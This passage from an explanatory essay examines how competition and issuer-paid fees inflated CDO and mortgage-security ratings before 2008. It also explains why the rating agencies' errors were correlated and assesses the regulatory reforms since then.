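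John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied these adjustments at S&P in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). The correlation between the AAA share that S&P's model supported and the share S&P approved was only 0.49, as Bae, Driss and Roberts report. If S&P had followed its model, the correlation would have been close to 1. The upward adjustments grew between 2004 and 2007, and were larger for CDOs for which the model supported a smaller AAA share. Plausible reasons for leniency, such as a good manager or spare interest income, did not explain the adjustments.

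Judgment can improve on a model, so an adjustment is not necessarily a favour to a client. S&P's figures alone also cannot show whether the agency was responding to Moody's. Griffin and colleagues therefore collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs that both had rated.

The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets in the same CDO were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely those defaults were correlated differed by 57%. When Griffin and colleagues ran both agencies' assumptions through their replica of S&P's model, the size of the AAA slice differed by an average of 6% of the whole CDO. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases.

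An agency that kept to its own standards would have had no reason to adjust more when its rival's model was more generous. Yet both agencies did:

- When S&P's model supported a AAA slice 10 points smaller than Moody's model did, S&P adjusted its result upwards by about 7 points.
- When Moody's model was the stricter one by 10 points, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5 points.

This could happen without analysts at the two agencies talking to each other, because both firms published their methods and a banker could tell one agency what the other was likely to approve. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse one particularly questionable CDO. The banker took it to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

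CDOs with large adjustments later did worse than others. They should have held up well if the adjustments were innocent, with S&P's analysts making up by hand for something that Moody's model captured and S&P's missed. An increase of one standard deviation in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a later S&P downgrade by 93%. For Moody's, the increase was between 32% and 42%. The agencies' original disagreements also returned, with S&P later cutting its rating by more than Moody's did where it had judged the assets riskier.

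Investors do not seem to have noticed the adjustments, since CDOs with larger ones paid no extra interest. An investor who saw AAA ratings from both agencies would not have known that one agency's model had supported a much smaller AAA slice.

The study has weak points. S&P's adjustments also followed Moody's model when S&P's own model was more generous, although S&P then had no competitive reason to move. Griffin and colleagues think this happened because banks usually designed their CDOs to fit Moody's model. The AAA slices were closer to what Moody's model supported, by about two percentage points on average. If they are right, some of S&P's apparent response came from the banks' choices. The researchers also had to rebuild Moody's model from its published methods, because Moody's did not disclose the results. They concluded that competitive pressure was the best explanation, but not the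 only possible one.

S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected its CDO model, which makes this explanation more convincing. The statistics suggest that the same pressure affected many individual deals.

### Large clients and the peak of the boom

Competition should lower rating quality most when an agency cannot afford to lose a client. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), He, Qian and Strahan tested this with mortgage-backed securities issued between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers got AAA ratings on a bigger share of their deals than small issuers did, and the large issuers' securities later lost more value, according to Bae, Driss and Roberts.

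A large client would matter to a monopoly agency too, but it could not threaten to take its business to another agency. The result fits the view that competition gave the big banks power over the agencies. But large issuers may also have been better at designing securities to pass the agencies' models, which would produce generous ratings and poor performance even if the agencies did them no favours.

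Some investors in these securities understood the danger. They demanded higher yields from large issuers, according to Griffin and colleagues' account of the study. On slices rated below AAA, they also demanded yields 7% to 9% higher (not percentage points) when a security had one rating instead of three. Buyers of these riskier slices treated missing ratings as a warning, as the models with rational investors assume. The large issuers' securities still lost more value.

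In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that standards for rating RMBS fell between 2005 and 2007. They also found that ratings were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, which Bolton and colleagues cite as support for the prediction that agencies inflate ratings more in good times.

The same three agencies dominated the market throughout those years, so a change in the number of competitors cannot explain the decline. Competition may have done more harm as fees grew and defaults seemed less likely. But the agencies could also have misjudged the newer, riskier loans, and they might have done so even without rivals. Falling standards at the peak are consistent with both explanations.

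### How much did competition matter?

For corporate bonds, researchers disagree about whether competition had any effect. Even if Becker and Milbourn are right that it did, the effect on the level of ratings was modest, between a tenth and a half of a notch for a typical increase in Fitch's market share. Their finding that ratings became worse at predicting defaults would be more serious, but it rests on few defaults.

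The case against competition is stronger for CDOs, where the agencies' adjustments followed their rivals' models and the CDOs with the largest adjustments did worse. The 2017 review goes further, saying there is strong evidence that competition led to inflated ratings of structured products. That is a fair reading of how the agencies behaved, but none of these studies compares the actual ratings with those a single agency would have given. If the same banks had paid that agency, it would also have had reason to please them.

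Competition also cannot account for most of the losses. Suppose S&P's model supported a AAA slice of 70% of a CDO and Moody's supported 80%, so S&P raised its figure to 77% to get closer to Moody's. That would cut the cushion beneath the AAA slice from 30% to 23%. At the average CDO loss of 65% that Cordell and colleagues estimated, the AAA slice would lose about 55% of its principal with the adjustment and 50% without it, because S&P's model was already badly wrong before the adjustment.

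## Why did the agencies' errors coincide?

Pressure from clients explains why S&P and Moody's stretched their models' results, but not why the models were so wrong to begin with, or why they were all wrong in the same direction. The three agencies had their own staff and software, but they mostly made the same mistakes on mortgage securities because they relied on the same loan files, the same short history of rising house prices and similar mathematics. If their mistakes had been different, some would have cancelled out.

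### What a third opinion adds

Let *s* again be the standard deviation of each agency's error, and *r* the correlation between any two agencies' errors. If an investor averages *n* ratings, the error in the average has this variance:

variance = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the *n* errors, which contains *s*² once for each agency and *r* × *s*² once for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agencies. Dividing that variance by *n*² gives the variance of the average error. Extra opinions shrink the second term in the brackets but do not change the first.

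| Correlation between errors | Variance that three opinions remove | Variance that 100 opinions remove | Number of independent opinions that three are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 99% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 20% | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | 3% | 5% | 1.03 |

If the agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three opinions removes only about 13% of the error variance and shrinks a typical error from two notches to 1.86. The formula holds for any advisers, including AI models, if the investor sees every opinion. If the issuer publishes only the most favorable ones, the ratings are also too high on average.

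Correlation does similar damage to the hope that a second agency will catch the first one's mistakes. If each agency wrongly passes a bad security with probability *p*, the chance that both pass it is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose each agency passes 5% of bad securities. If their errors are independent, both agencies pass only one bad security in 400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both pass about one in 25, and the second agency catches only about a fifth of the bad securities that the first one passes.

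Nobody knows the true correlation for mortgage securities, and it can't be estimated from a single housing crash. But the shared part of the error was clearly large. Griffin and colleagues calculated AAA slices from Moody's and S&P's assumptions and found that they differed by only 6% of the CDO on average. A typical junior AAA slice had a cushion of 25%, but the average mortgage CDO lost 65% of its value. The cushion was therefore about 40 percentage points too small, a shortfall much larger than the six-point difference between the agencies.

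### The same loan files

Each agency began with the arranger's loan tape, and none checked it against the borrowers' documents. Suppose a borrower owes $190,000 on a house worth $200,000, but a generous appraiser values the house at $220,000. The tape shows a loan of 86% of the house's value instead of 95%. All the agencies' models then overstate the borrower's stake in the house, and adding more agencies doesn't correct the error.

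Some of the gaps in the tapes were visible. According to *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012), lenders gave each loan a code showing whether they had verified the borrower's income and assets, had written down what the borrower stated, or had not asked. The agencies and investors could see that lenders were checking less and less, and could allow for that in their estimates. But they could not recover the missing incomes from the tape, and neither could a second or third agency.

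### A short history of rising prices

The agencies also had to estimate how likely loans and securities were to default together. Take ten bonds that each have a 10% chance of default, and a security that loses money only if at least four of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1.3%. If the bonds all default together or not at all, it is 10%, nearly eight times higher, even though each bond is just as risky as before.

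Real defaults are somewhere in between, because borrowers live in the same economy. Suppose house prices rise in four periods out of five and fall in the fifth. Each bond has a 5% chance of default when prices rise and a 30% chance when they fall. The average chance is still 10%, and the correlation between any two bonds' defaults is only 0.11, but the chance that at least four default is now 7.1%.

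An analyst whose records cover only the good periods will see a default rate of 5% and no sign that defaults cluster. The analyst will then estimate the chance of four or more defaults at 0.1%, which is about 70 times too low. A rival with the same records will get the same answer, however carefully both work.

Lenders made less than $100 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, so for most of the market, the agencies had no record of defaults in a housing slump. At Moody's, the CDO group had no good model of how mortgage securities might fail together. Gary Witt, a former manager there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission how the group estimated the correlations. He said they "made them up" by asking analysts how related they thought the securities were.

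Moody's later built a statistical model, but used data from years when house prices were rising and few borrowers fell behind. Moody's raised its correlation estimate for securities from the same region or with the same company collecting the payments, then made other choices that lowered it. According to *The CDO Machine*, Moody's ended up estimating that two mortgage securities were less correlated than two securities backed by car loans or credit card debt. The other major agencies took a similar approach. After the collapse, Moody's adopted a correlation two to three times higher.

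Fitch's mortgage model had the same weakness. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove the model, and Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and house prices that rose by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% a year, in which case the damage might reach AA or AAA slices. This account comes from First Pacific's chief executive, who had reason to advertise his firm's foresight, but he gave it in June 2007, before the mass downgrades began.

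The mathematics was similar too. Fitch's Default VECTOR, Moody's CDOROM and S&P's CDO Evaluator all used versions of a copula model. In the simplest kind, the computer draws a random score for every bond in the pool, and a bond with a 5% chance of default fails if its score lands in the lowest 5%. The scores are correlated, so a bad draw for one bond makes a bad draw for the others more likely. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often losses reach each slice.

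With a high enough correlation, any of these programs would have shown that CDOs built from mortgage securities were dangerous, so the shared formula did not make a shared mistake inevitable. But the data contained no national fall in house prices, and the programs could account for one only if someone decided to add it.

### How small errors grew

The top investment grades leave little room for error. Moody's allowed an Aaa security an expected loss of less than $16 per $1 million over five years, compared with $6,050 for one rated Baa1, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). An analyst who underestimates the expected loss by a few thousand dollars per million can therefore give the top grade to a security that belongs near the bottom of investment grade.

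CDOs made this worse because their ratings were based on other ratings. Moody's CDO analysts mostly used the grades their colleagues had given the mortgage securities to look up default probabilities, and did not re-examine the home loans. If the first rating was too high, the CDO analysts repeated the mistake and added a second one about correlation.

Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives an example of how such errors grow. Suppose 100 mortgages each have a 5% chance of default, and a slice of the pool fails if at least ten of them default. That slice has a 2.8% chance of failing. If a CDO pools 100 such slices, and a slice of the CDO fails if at least ten of them fail, the CDO slice has only a 0.05% chance of failing.

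If the true chance of default on each mortgage is 6% instead of 5%, the chance of default rises to 7.75% for the first slice and 24.7% for the CDO slice. An error of one percentage point makes the CDO slice about 500 times more likely to default. Correlation causes none of this increase, because all the mortgage defaults in this example are independent.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, used a more realistic simulation of 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default within five years and a 50% recovery rate. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, a bottom slice took the first 6% of losses, a middle slice the next 6% and a senior slice the rest. They then combined the 40 middle slices, which had the lowest investment-grade rating, into a second CDO and divided it in the same way. The new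 middle slice qualified for a AAA rating.

They then changed the assumptions about the bonds and rated everything again:

| Assumption about the bonds | Senior slice of an original pool | Middle slice of the second CDO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default, correlation 0.2 | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% default | AAA | BBB range |
| 10% default | A range | below the rating scale |
| Correlation 0.4 | A range | B range |
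| Correlation 0.6 | BBB range | C |

The original senior slice could lose its top grade without losing much money. When the default probability doubled to 10%, its expected payment fell by 0.01%, while that of the second CDO's middle slice fell by half. AAA mortgage securities and AAA CDOs differed in much the same way during the crisis.

The simulation makes the second CDO look safer than real ones were, because it treats defaults in different pools as independent. Real CDOs had much less variety. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 70% of the securities in the average CDO were mortgage securities, and another 19% were slices of other CDOs backed by housing. About three quarters of the CDOs consisted of mortgages from two years, 2005 and 2006.

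Pooling also means that an agency finds out later that its ratings are wrong. A company can fail for reasons of its own, such as a bad product or a dishonest manager, so an agency that rates companies too generously will see scattered defaults and can adjust. A large pool evens out individual bad luck, leaving the risk of a slump that hits most borrowers at once. Coval and colleagues compare the senior slices to insurance against an economic catastrophe. Slices that were rated too generously perform as well as correctly rated ones until the slump comes, and then thousands of ratings fail together.

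### Building a pool to pass

The agencies published or sold their models, so arrangers could also find the weak spots and exploit them without deceiving an agency. Fitch, for example, offered its CDO model as a spreadsheet that anyone could download.

Suppose a model predicts a 4% loss on each of two groups of loans, but one group will lose 4% and the other 7%, for a reason the model leaves out. Lenders charge the riskier borrowers more interest, so the bank fills its pool with their loans and keeps the extra income. The model may have been right on average for all the loans in the country, but it underestimates losses in this pool by three percentage points.

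When a security needs two ratings, the pool of assets behind it has to pass two agencies' models. A risk that only one model misses is of little use to the bank arranging the deal, since the other agency will demand a bigger cushion for it. The most profitable assets are those whose risk both models underestimate. Banks that choose assets this way will tend to collect the risks that both agencies have overlooked, so the agencies' errors will be more closely correlated on the finished securities than on mortgages in general.

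No study has measured how much of the failure came from this kind of selection, but people who built CDOs described their work in similar terms. Wing Chau, whose firms managed CDOs mostly for Merrill Lynch, saw his job as creating structures that the agencies would approve and investors would buy. He trusted the ratings partly because they were consistent. He told the Commission that their stability had lulled him, and that the agencies "did a very good job of making everything consistent".

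### Was it an honest mistake?

Foote and colleagues, three economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, think most people in the mortgage business sincerely believed house prices would keep rising. On this view, the agencies all made the same error because nearly everyone made it, and changing who paid them would not have helped.

Their main evidence is a Lehman Brothers report from August 2005, which estimated losses on a new pool of subprime loans. If house prices fell by 5% a year, the analysts expected the pool to lose 17.1%. They called this case "meltdown" and gave it a probability of 5%. They gave 15% to a case with flat prices and losses of 11.1%, and the other 80% to cases in which prices kept rising and the pool lost no more than about 6%.

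The loss estimates were good. By 2012 the expected loss on similar loans was about 22%, after house prices had fallen further than in Lehman's "meltdown" scenario. The analysts understood what would happen if prices fell and were wrong mainly about how likely that was. Their optimism had little basis in history, since house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. But others were optimistic too, and analysts at JPMorgan still expected a quick recovery well into 2007.

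How people invested their own money is better evidence of what they believed than what they wrote in reports. Bear Stearns executives invested heavily in two of the firm's hedge funds, which held subprime securities and suffered enormous losses in 2007. Foote and colleagues also cite a study that found that managers who worked in securitization were no less likely than other people to buy a house at the peak. Large losses at the banks are weaker evidence, because a banker can collect a bonus on a deal that later ruins the bank.

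Many of the investors who profited from betting against subprime securities were outsiders with no special information. The hedge fund manager John Paulson had never traded mortgages before he made $15 billion this way. His team worked out that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-term trend, a calculation that anyone at a rating agency could have done.

AIG made the same mistake about housing as the agencies, even though issuers were not paying it to grade anything. It insured the safest slices of CDOs, used its own models to decide how much risk to accept, and suffered some of the largest losses of the crisis. AIG did collect premiums, so it also had a reason to be optimistic. But its losses suggest that ending the agencies' dependence on issuers would not by itself have corrected their view of housing.

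### What the shared forecast cannot explain

The forecast explains the ratings of ordinary mortgage securities fairly well. A AAA slice of a subprime RMBS with the average cushion of 23% would have avoided losses even in Lehman's "meltdown" scenario. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage securities created in 2006.

The forecast does not justify the AAA ratings on CDOs. Losses of 8% on the home loans were enough to wipe out the BBB slices, so a CDO made of those slices would have failed in Lehman's "meltdown" case and probably in its flat-price case as well. Lehman put the combined probability of those two cases at 20%.

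In Fitch's figures for corporate bonds, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, the chance of default within ten years is 0.19% for AAA and 7.26% for BBB-, the lowest investment grade. On Lehman's probabilities, a CDO made of BBB slices should have had a junk rating. Even if only the "meltdown" scenario, with its 5% probability, caused a default, the CDO would have been near the bottom of investment grade. To justify AAA, an agency would have had to believe that the chance of house prices just staying flat was about one in 500, which goes far beyond ordinary optimism.

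Foote and colleagues recognise that the CDO ratings need a separate explanation, since investors lost money on about 90% of the AAA CDO securities from 2006. They point to the division of labour inside the banks and agencies. Mortgage analysts studied individual loans and could calculate what would happen if prices fell. CDO analysts worked separately and had learned their trade on company bonds, where past correlations are a good guide. They found that BBB mortgage securities had never failed together in large numbers, and assumed they never would.

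Mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB slices, but the bank kept creating CDOs from those slices and buying them. Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened.

They also argue that the issuer-pays model cannot be to blame for the CDO ratings, because issuers paid for the much better RMBS ratings too. This is a fair objection to the claim that fees explain everything, but it doesn't rule out fees as a partial cause. The simulation by Coval and colleagues shows that the same amount of leniency does far more damage in a CDO than in an RMBS. CDO analysts also had more freedom to be lenient, because there was so little default data to check their ratings against.

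### How belief and incentives worked together

Shared optimism cannot explain why the agencies departed from their own standards. An agency that only expects house prices to rise has no reason to rate a larger slice of a deal AAA than its model supports, or to delay a better model because clients dislike it. Some staff did not share the optimism. In December 2006 an analytical manager at one agency called the CDO market a monster and hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

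Incentives probably mattered most in determining which mistakes persisted. Bankers complained, asked for an exception or took the deal elsewhere when an agency's assumptions were too strict, but no client had any reason to mention assumptions that were too lenient. Even if the agencies' original mistakes had been random, this pressure would have removed the strict ones and left the lenient ones. Over time, without anyone intending it, all three agencies would have erred in the same direction.

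Witt's experience at Moody's shows how an honest error could last. He proposed examining the mortgage securities inside a few CDOs to check whether the agency's assumptions about the securities and the CDOs were consistent. His superiors approved, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed. His group had to develop new methods in its spare time, though the company was very profitable. Assuming a higher correlation would have shrunk the AAA slices and displeased clients, so the business lost nothing in the short run by leaving the question open.

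The optimism in turn made it easier to give in to clients. An analyst who expects house prices to keep rising can loosen a standard and believe that no investor will lose money as a result. For several years this seemed correct, because borrowers who got into trouble could refinance or sell their houses at a profit.

The ratings may also have helped produce those results. Coval and colleagues argue that demand for overrated securities cut the cost of borrowing and fuelled the rise in house prices. If so, the agencies were partly testing their models on data their own ratings had improved. Foote and colleagues doubt this, because housing and other markets have had bubbles without securitization. They think expectations of rising prices caused the expansion of credit. The two effects could easily have reinforced each other, but neither paper measures how much of the boom came from the ratings.

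Failing together also protected the agencies afterwards. If only one had been badly wrong, issuers and investors could have moved to the other two. Since all three were wrong, no established agency had a clean record, and the same three firms still dominate the industry.

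## Did the reforms after 2008 remove the conflict?

After 2008, lawmakers tried to change who paid for ratings, who saw the loan data and which rules required a grade, with limited success. Issuers still pay for most ratings and choose which agencies to hire. In January 2025 the SEC still described issuer-pay as the industry's primary business model. The agencies also had only a short record of housing slumps to work from, which no reform could change.

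### Paying for the work instead of the grade

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch under which banks would have to pay up front for an agency's review of mortgage securities, whether or not they used its rating.

Bolton and colleagues tested this plan in their model. An upfront fee is the same for a good report and a bad one, so the agency gains nothing by lying. But the issuer can collect several honest reports and publish only the best. In the model, upfront fees therefore stop rating inflation, but they don't stop issuers from shopping for ratings unless agencies must also disclose every rating an issuer requests.

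The agreement partly addressed ratings shopping, because the agencies promised to disclose which deals banks had brought to them for review. Brian Clarkson, by then president of Moody's, had admitted that the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals". In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, knowing which agencies saw a deal is enough to prevent shopping, but it doesn't help investors who take published ratings at face value.

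Disclosure also misses any ratings shopping a bank does by running an agency's model before it approaches the agency. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also worry that an agency with a guaranteed fee would spend less on accurate models, and suggest that regulators oversee the agencies' methods. But American law, which lets the SEC check whether an agency follows its own procedures, forbids it to regulate whether those procedures are any good.

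Even with upfront fees, an agency still depends on repeat business. Suppose it charges $500,000 a deal and a client is likely to bring four more. If a harsh rating makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, the rating costs the agency an expected $600,000 in future fees. In the earlier example of a housing boom, the expected cost of lying was $360,000, so the agency would still lie.

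The agreement never had a proper test, because banks had almost stopped creating subprime securities by the time Cuomo announced it.

### Letting someone else choose the agency

An issuer can't reward a lenient agency if it doesn't choose the agency. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a board supervised by the SEC should choose the agency that would give each new structured security its initial rating. The issuer would still pay. The Senate adopted his amendment by 64 votes to 35, but the final Dodd-Frank Act, that year's overhaul of American financial regulation, only required the SEC to study the idea.

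The SEC asked for public comments in May 2011 and sent Congress a report on assigned ratings in December 2012 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*), but it never adopted the plan.

Franken's plan addressed the conflict more directly than any other American proposal, but it had problems. If the board assigned deals at random, a careless agency would get as much work as a careful one. The board could instead favour agencies with good records, but a good record in structured finance is weak evidence of quality until a slump comes. In 2006 all three agencies would have looked excellent. Investors might also have treated a rating from a government-appointed agency as an official endorsement and checked even less for themselves.

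Nor would assignment have corrected the errors that came from the agencies' shared data.

### Showing the data to unhired agencies

In 2009 the SEC expanded Rule 17g-5, which covers the agencies' conflicts of interest, to try to stop banks from withholding data to block unwanted ratings. A bank that hires an agency to rate a structured security must now post the data it provides on a password-protected website, where other NRSROs can use it. An agency the bank had rejected could then publish its own rating and embarrass a rival that had been too generous.

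Unhired agencies have seldom used the data for this purpose, because they have no commercial reason to contradict their rivals. A full analysis takes weeks, nobody pays for it, and it may annoy a bank that the agency hopes to work for next time. Bolton and colleagues described unsolicited ratings as extremely rare in 2010, and the rule did little to change that. Agencies left out of a deal have sometimes published critical comments on it, which costs less than rating it.

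It also had a large gap. The SEC temporarily exempted deals outside the United States in May 2010 and had extended the exemption six times by November 2017, according to its *NRSRO Orders and Notices*.

With each rating, an agency must now also publish a form that assesses the quality of its data and explains how sensitive the rating is to its assumptions. If the final rating of an asset-backed security differs materially from the result of an important model, the agency must record why. This rule covers the kind of adjustment that John Griffin and Dragon Tang found in S&P's CDO ratings. But the agency keeps the record for SEC inspectors, so investors still can't see how much larger a AAA slice is than the model supported.

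### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act also required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, so that the rules would no longer create demand for high grades. Bank regulators, for example, replaced ratings with formulas that calculate how much capital a bank needs against a structured security.

This did not bind state insurance regulators. They act together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which since 2004 has let insurers skip the NAIC's credit review for most bonds that an NRSRO has rated. The NAIC converts the agency's rating into one of its own grades, which helps determine how much capital the insurer must hold. After the crisis, the NAIC did develop a separate analysis for mortgage securities, because the agencies disagreed so much about them.

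Private demand for ratings has proved harder to reduce. Many investment contracts and guidelines still require ratings from particular agencies, often Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Some bond indices include only securities that specified agencies have rated. Index funds have to follow their indices closely, so their managers have little freedom to leave out a bond whose rating they doubt. Index funds' share of the assets in American long-term funds grew from 21% in 2011 to 43% in 2021, the SEC reports, citing the Investment Company Institute.

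An attempt to make the agencies legally liable showed how much the market still depended on them. Senator Jack Reed had argued at the Senate Banking Committee's 2009 hearing that investors who sued an agency should at least be able to see its internal documents. The Dodd-Frank Act made such suits easier and ended an exemption that had protected agencies from liability for ratings quoted in a prospectus. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. But SEC rules required a prospectus for asset-backed securities to state the ratings, so new public sales of these securities stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement, and it later extended that promise indefinitely.

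### More agencies to choose from

The 2006 reform act was supposed to open the industry to competitors. Ten agencies had the NRSRO label by June 2008, and eleven had it in January 2026. The three largest firms earned 91.9% of the agencies' combined revenue in 2023, down from 94.1% in 2020. In Britain they had about 92% of the market in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which investors pay, had 1.9%.

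Structured finance is more competitive than these totals suggest. Two smaller firms, DBRS and Kroll, have taken a large share of some markets. The table gives the percentage of new American securities, by value, that each agency rated in the first half of 2024. Each row adds up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings.

| Type of security | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Kroll | DBRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
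| Residential mortgage securities | 14.8% | 12.9% | 62.6% | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| Commercial mortgage securities | 23.4% | 52.1% | 62.5% | 48.1% | 22.4% |
| Other asset-backed securities | 54.5% | 52.4% | 49.1% | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| CLOs | 54.4% | 47.5% | 41.0% | 0.7% | 0% |

S&P and Moody's rated most of the mortgage securities that failed in the crisis, but they now rate fairly few new ones. Bancroft (2025) reported in *Fitch Still Tops in RMBS, S&P Takes Crown in ABS* that Fitch, Kroll and DBRS dominated that business throughout 2024. Market share can also change quickly. Moody's rated 33.6% of new residential mortgage securities in 2022 and 7.3% in 2023. These figures show that banks can manage without even the best-known agencies, though not whether banks left Moody's because it was stricter, more expensive or slower.

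The European Union went further than the United States in regulating how issuers use competing agencies. Its 2013 rules require at least two ratings for every structured security and ask issuers to consider hiring a small agency. They also made issuers of resecuritisations, which are securities built from other structured securities, change agencies every four years. Rotation weakens the incentive to win repeat business, because an agency that will have to leave anyway gains less by pleasing the client. The European Commission had proposed rotation for a much wider range of debt, but the final rule covered only resecuritisations. That market had almost disappeared, since few investors wanted a new CDO made of mortgage securities after 2008.

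The double-rating rule covers many more deals but changes less. American mortgage securities generally already had two ratings before the crisis. Bolton and colleagues calculated that two compulsory ratings would be better than one, but their model had only two agencies, so the issuer could not choose between them. In Europe the issuer chooses which agencies to use, and the best two ratings out of five overstate quality about twice as much, on average, as the best two out of three. A two-rating rule combined with more agencies can therefore make selection worse.

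### Rules for the agencies' staff

Regulators also tried to separate the people who rate securities from the people who sell ratings. Rule 17g-5 now forbids an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helped determine it also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations. The agencies must have independent directors, and the SEC examines each agency every year.

These examinations still find the old problems. At one small agency in 2024, a senior employee who took part in sales also helped determine ratings. Examiners had earlier found that a small agency's performance targets encouraged analysts to work as quickly as possible, regardless of quality. Large firms have also broken the rule. In November 2022, S&P agreed to pay $20 million after its sales staff pressed analysts to rate a 2017 mortgage deal to match mistaken feedback given earlier to the issuer.

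In September 2024 the SEC also took action against six agencies, including the three largest, for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. This failure matters because much of what is known about the agencies' conduct before 2008 comes from such messages.

Some of the rules make it harder for small agencies to compete. An agency may not rate a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, as the SEC explained in a 2026 order. The limit rarely affects a firm the size of Moody's, but a small agency can exceed it with one big client. The SEC has therefore given several young agencies, including Kroll, temporary exemptions.

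In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency founded in 1995, from its limits on client concentration. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that, according to the firm, a client had asked for an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025. The SEC put the agency's independence from a single client ahead of helping a small competitor grow.

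The same week, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026), the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to resume rating government debt and asset-backed securities, more than ten years after banning it from rating either. The SEC rejected the firm's application in August, and Egan-Jones responded with a plan to win registration later.

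Enforcement also depends on having enough staff. The SEC's workforce shrank by 18% in 2025, and the units that oversee investment and credit ratings lost the most staff, according to *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*, PYMNTS's account of a Government Accountability Office report.

### How the agencies rated after the crisis

When rating commercial mortgage securities in early 2011, S&P told investors it was using one method to judge whether borrowers could cover their debt payments, but used a more lenient one. This resembled Moody's unpublished Aaa standard, but it happened after Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act. In July 2011 S&P had to withdraw its preliminary ratings from a nearly complete $1.5 billion deal, and banks stopped hiring it to rate a large part of the market.

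S&P introduced new criteria in 2012 and published an article claiming that securities rated under them could survive conditions like those of the Great Depression. The SEC found the article false and misleading. Its original author had complained that colleagues were turning it into a sales pitch. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay $58 million to the SEC and $19 million to New York and Massachusetts over these and other failings, and to stop rating new securities of this kind for a year. A few weeks later it reached a separate, much larger settlement over its pre-crisis ratings.

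In *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker studied how S&P behaved after losing this business. Most commercial mortgage securities have ratings from several agencies, so they could compare S&P's grade with its rivals' grades for the same security. S&P became more generous relative to its rivals and won back some of the lost deals.

The agencies had always argued that a damaged reputation would force a firm to be stricter. S&P seems to have become more lenient instead, because banks decided whether to hire it and many of them wanted high ratings. Comparing S&P's new ratings with its rivals' doesn't prove that S&P's were wrong, since the rivals may have been too harsh.

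Agencies that entered the market after the crisis did not bring stricter standards to structured finance either. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent found that these agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones, especially to securities that pay their holders only the interest on a pool of loans. As the newcomers' share of a product grew, the established agencies' ratings seem to have become more generous too. Flynn and Ghent call this evidence suggestive, though they used measures of market share that the established agencies' own ratings could not have influenced. They also found that the established agencies gave higher ratings where issuers shopped around more.

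This was a favourable time for competition to work. The old agencies' reputations were very poor, and they could earn little extra by inflating ratings because the market had shrunk. The newcomers could have won investors' trust by being strict, as S&P did when it began rating insurers. In structured finance, however, they first had to persuade a bank to hire them.

Corporate bond ratings moved in the other direction. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, found that agencies gave companies lower ratings after the act and warned more often about companies that did not default. Investors also learned less from downgrades than before. The agencies were apparently protecting themselves against criticism, which made their ratings more cautious but not more accurate.

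The difference between the two markets probably comes from clients' bargaining power. A company gains little by threatening to leave Moody's or S&P, which would rate its bonds anyway, but a bank arranging a mortgage deal can still choose two of five agencies.

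## Are ratings more accurate when the investor pays?

Banks can press agencies for high grades because banks choose the agency and pay it. One remedy is to go back to charging investors, who lose money when a rating is too high. Evidence from corporate bonds partly supports this idea, though investors have good reason not to pay for ratings that others can use for free. The remedy works badly for investors such as American life insurers, because they can hold less capital when their bonds have higher ratings.

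### S&P before and after 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did so in July 1974. Between those dates, the same bond could have a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

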